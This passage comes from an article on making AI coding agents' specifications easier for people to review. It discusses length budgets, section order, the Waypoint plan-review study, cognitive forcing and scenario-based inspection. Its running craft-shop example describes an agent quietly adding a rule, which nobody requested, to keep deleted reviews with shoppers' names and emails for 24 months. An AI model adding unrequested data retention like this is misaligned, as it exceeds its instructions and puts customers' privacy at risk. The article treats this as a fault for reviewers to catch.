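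Three of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed already relied on small increments and tests, because an approved plan didn't guarantee the result. One wanted every plan to include instructions for trying the application by hand.

Trying out a rough version can expose mistakes that a reader would miss. The craft shop's owner could open a rough review form, pretend to have received a craft as a gift, and discover within a minute that the form requires an order number. But the trial wouldn't reveal that the shop keeps deleted reviews for 24 months, because shoppers can't tell whether a deleted review has been kept or erased. The document still has to state hidden behaviour like this, and somebody has to read it.

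Splitting a feature into small pieces also doesn't help much if each piece comes with its own spec package, as Eberhardt found with his second increment. Running all of Spec Kit for each of five pieces would probably increase the total reading. Writing one short spec for the whole feature, then building it in several small steps, avoids this. Yeret Agility's *Spec-Driven Development Isn't Waterfall Unless You're Using It That Way* similarly argues that a complete spec makes sense for minutes or hours of an agent's work, while a spec for days or weeks of work should be limited to outcomes and assumptions.

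### Set a length budget for everything the person approves

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* recommends keeping a spec under 1,500 words, or under 15 minutes of reading. The paper also describes an experiment with a 926-word spec for a simple coding agent, written by a language model. Claude Code built a working agent from the spec without manual edits. That agent then built another version of itself from the same spec, and both versions passed a manual check against it.

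This shows that a short spec can be enough to build a small program, but it doesn't test for a length limit. Nobody compared specs of 1,500 and 3,000 words or counted the errors that reviewers missed. The paper says it is unclear whether the method works for much larger specs. It mentions one of about 34,900 words, which would take nearly six hours to study carefully at 100 words a minute.

At that pace, 1,500 words take 15 minutes. The median Spec Kit spec, at 1,286 words, fits the budget, but Eberhardt's first package was nearly ten times over it. A limit on spec.md alone would therefore change little, and the agent could meet it by moving text into the plan. The budget should cover every file the person has to approve.

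An agent working to a length limit might cut something important. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* suggests giving the spec to two engineers or two independent models and comparing how their programs behave. If one version of the craft shop lets gift recipients post reviews and the other doesn't, the spec needs a line saying whether they can. This check requires a second build, and it misses the problem when both versions behave in the same unwanted way.

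OpenSpec suggests leaving out of a spec anything that developers could change without altering externally visible behaviour. That would rightly remove file paths and component names, but applied too literally, it would also remove the 24-month rule, since shoppers can't see the hidden copy. OpenSpec also lists privacy constraints as good spec content, so anyone shortening a spec needs to apply both pieces of advice.

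### Put the decisions first and show what changed

Rearranging the text is less risky than cutting it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools first present the sections on what to build, and treat implementation sections as optional. OpenSpec's *Reviewing a Change* recommends reading the proposal first, then the requirements, then the tasks. If the proposal solves the wrong problem, the reviewer can send it back without reading the rest.

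The guide ends with a seven-point "two-minute checklist", but two minutes is optimistic. The change specs for a typical change take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, not counting the proposal and the task list. The guide also says the most valuable catch is something the user forgot to mention, and people rarely notice omissions when they hurry.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that later review rounds show revised acceptance criteria as differences from the previous version. OpenSpec's change specs already do this for existing behaviour. In one example, a session expires after 15 minutes of inactivity, with "Previously: 30 minutes" beside the new rule. Showing differences would also help with the problem Pacheco described, where an objection led the agent to rewrite the surrounding text, because reviewers could see every line the agent changed. However, the differences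 don't show an unchanged line that the revision now contradicts.

Labels could show the reader where a decision came from. Some of the developers surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues wanted help with design documents. Based on their answers, the researchers proposed a tool that marks its inputs to each section as supported, inferred or awaiting confirmation. An "inferred" label beside "24 months" would have shown the craft shop's owner that the figure was a guess. Such labelling depends on the agent recognising its own guesses, and the survey asked developers what they wanted without testing what works.

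### What happened when developers reviewed a reorganised plan

Waypoint, the tool built by Felder and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. A plan starts with the expected result, what is out of scope, and which code and documents the agent couldn't reach. For each assumption, the agent cites evidence, such as a project file, or names a check that will test it. If it can do neither, it has to state what happens if the assumption is false. For unusual decisions, it also lists the alternatives it rejected.

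Each phase of the plan ends with yes-or-no criteria, each marked either for the agent to test or for a person to judge. Lists of edits and other code-level details are in collapsed blocks, which the agent still receives in full. Before finishing, the agent rereads its draft once to find unstated assumptions and once to collapse text the reviewer doesn't need.

The 16 developers in the timed experiment each used Waypoint for one feature and the built-in plan mode for another, in a balanced order. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange and pin bookmarks in a list.

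Waypoint changed what people asked for:

| Subject of the developer's request or comment | Built-in mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Implementation choices | 7 | 6 |
| Clarification | 11 | 17 |
| More detail | 3 | 8 |
| Presentation of the plan | 12 | 7 |
| Steering the agent or session | 8 | 2 |
| Endorsement | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

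In the built-in mode, 37% of requests were about the plan's presentation or managing the agent, compared with 11% in Waypoint. Developers rarely rewrote the plan themselves. In Waypoint, they left 56 comments and made two direct edits to the text. One developer asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the remaining time shown, and the agent built this as requested.

Participants also felt more in control with Waypoint, rating their control at 4.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.25 without it. They gave higher ratings to their ability to judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 compared with 3.13) and their willingness to let the agent carry out the plan alone (3.88 compared with 3.38). But they did no better on a quiz that tested their understanding of the code base and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have failed to detect a modest gain.

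The code from all 32 accepted plans passed the tests of the required behaviour, but so did 16 implementations that agents built without a plan, so those tests can't show whether either kind of review helped. The tests also missed serious omissions. One agent working from a built-in plan wrote the server code but none of the planned web and mobile screens, and its work still passed every test.

Other checks favoured Waypoint:

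| Average or count over 16 implementations | Built-in mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| New test cases written by the agent | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Implementations that broke an existing test | 2 | 0 |
| Implementations that passed type checking | 13 | 15 |
| Agent's working time | 15.0 min | 21.7 min |
| Cost | $3.29 | $4.15 |

(Type checking is an automatic search for code that uses data inconsistently.)

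The study compared two whole workflows, so it can't show whether the assumptions, the comments or the collapsed detail caused the difference in results. Waypoint's agents also had instructions to run each check and record the evidence, which may explain the additional tests better than anything the reviewers did. The researchers were testing their own tool on two features of one application.

### Faster review or better review?

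Waypoint hides detail to save the reader's attention, but participants spent the saved attention on other things, and review and revision took more than twice as long as in the built-in mode. The extra time led agents to carry out more of the developers' own requests, with 31 across the 16 Waypoint plans compared with 11 across the 16 built-in plans. That is 1.25 more requests per plan for about ten more minutes, or roughly eight minutes per additional request.

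Whether eight minutes is worth spending depends on the request. It seems like a lot for another test in a hobby project and very little for a limit on how long a shop keeps its customers' data. The participants made a similar distinction. Fourteen of the 16 said Waypoint would make them more confident about large or risky changes, and one preferred the built-in mode for small bug fixes.

Review time alone is a poor measure of success, because a tool could halve it by hiding a plan's assumptions, and people would then approve plans faster but catch fewer defects. A lighter process is an improvement only if reviewers don't approve defective specs more often than before, which a team can check by planting errors in specs.

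### Answer questions and set criteria before reading the draft

The agent can ask about an open decision instead of guessing and leaving the person to spot the guess. OpenSpec has an optional exploring step in which the agent studies the code, asks questions and challenges assumptions before it drafts anything. Kiro asks its questions at the start of a Quick Spec session. Spec Kit's optional clarify command runs after the agent has written the spec but before it plans the design.

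In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals each wrote one specification for an AI and one for a human colleague. They gave the colleague a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI rigid, detailed instructions because they didn't trust it to work out what they meant. Ideally, they wanted an AI that would question the goal first, point out ambiguities and push back on unclear requests. They never ran the specifications, so the study doesn't show whether such questions lead to shorter documents or fewer mistakes.

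Questions take time to answer, and the agent can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. A badly worded question can also anchor the person as firmly as a draft would. For example, "Should the shop keep deleted reviews for 12 or 24 months?" presupposes that the shop should keep them, while "What should happen when a shopper deletes a review?" leaves that decision open.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else. To test this, they propose comparing criteria that people wrote, criteria that people reviewed and criteria that nobody checked.

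A person who has to approve every criterion separately may soon stop reading them. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 criteria, about 13 per plan. To avoid this problem, Felder and colleagues did not require developers to confirm assumptions and decisions. Waypoint treats them as accepted unless the developer objects, which saves clicks but could let an unread assumption through. A reasonable compromise would be to require separate approval only for criteria that the agent added without being asked. In the craft shop, the 24-month rule would need its own approval, but the rule that shoppers can give a star rating would not.

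Writing a few criteria before opening the draft is a stronger safeguard against anchoring. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it.

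People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This is a reason to be careful with satisfaction scores, including Waypoint's high ones, because people may find an effective check annoying. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from the designs.

Reading the spec seems too weak to serve as the forcing step, although Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it does. A person can approve a spec without reading it, or read it and go along with the draft without forming an independent view. The craft shop's owner could instead spend three minutes writing down who can post a review, what happens when someone deletes one, and what the site must never publish. Comparing those answers with the draft would expose the 24-month rule, if the owner had thought about deletion.

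### Give each reader a particular kind of fault to find

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared ways of reading requirements in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*. Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, inspected two requirements documents. Some readers had no set method and some had a general checklist. Others had a "scenario", here meaning a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. Each member of a scenario team looked for a different class.

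Teams with scenarios found about 35% more faults. Their members were better at finding the faults they were looking for and no worse at finding the rest. Readers with checklists did no better than readers without any method, which is a reason for caution about general checklists like OpenSpec's, although OpenSpec's questions differ from those in the study. The participants were students reviewing documents written by people, and some later replications found no advantage for scenarios.

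A person reviewing alone could use the method in separate passes. For the craft shop, the reviewer might first check who requested each piece of personal data, who can see it and when the shop erases it, which would lead straight to the 24 months. In a second pass, they might follow a gift recipient from opening the parcel to posting a review, which would lead to the order number. Each pass takes more time, and somebody has to choose the procedures, so the method suits risky features better than routine ones.

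### One requirement, rewritten for its reviewer

The following invented requirement is typical of what an agent might write for the craft shop:

> Requirement 7, Review Deletion and Retention, is mandatory. It lets shoppers delete their own reviews so that the site reflects their current opinions. Several sellers have raised concerns about reviews disappearing without explanation. When a shopper selects Delete, the system shall ask for confirmation. Once the shopper confirms, it shall remove the review from the product page, stop displaying it to other shoppers, recalculate the craft's average rating, and retain the review for 24 months. If the deletion fails, the system shall inform the shopper. The `ReviewService` class sets the `deletedAt` field in the `reviews` table, which also stores the shopper's full name and email address. The `DeleteReviewDialog` component in `reviews/delete.tsx`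 displays the confirmation message.

A version for the owner could look like this:

> **Deleting a review**
>
> A shopper can delete their own review after confirming. The review disappears from the site, and the craft's average rating changes to match.
>
> **Needs your decision:** The agent proposes to keep a hidden copy for 24 months, with the shopper's full name and email address. Nobody asked for this.
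>
> **For the agent:** classes and files are in design.md.

The original has 193 words and the rewrite has 61, which cuts the time needed to study it carefully from about two minutes to less than 40 seconds. The rewrite also puts the retention period next to the personal data. In the original, they were four lines apart. The whole package shrinks by less, because the 30 words about classes and files moved to design.md.

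The owner also loses some information. If sellers really have complained about disappearing reviews, the owner no longer sees that reason to keep a copy. The numbered criteria were easier to turn into tests. The most serious loss is the sixth criterion, whose boilerplate included a real requirement that shoppers should know when a deletion has failed. The sentence "If the deletion fails, the site tells the shopper" would restore it in nine words.
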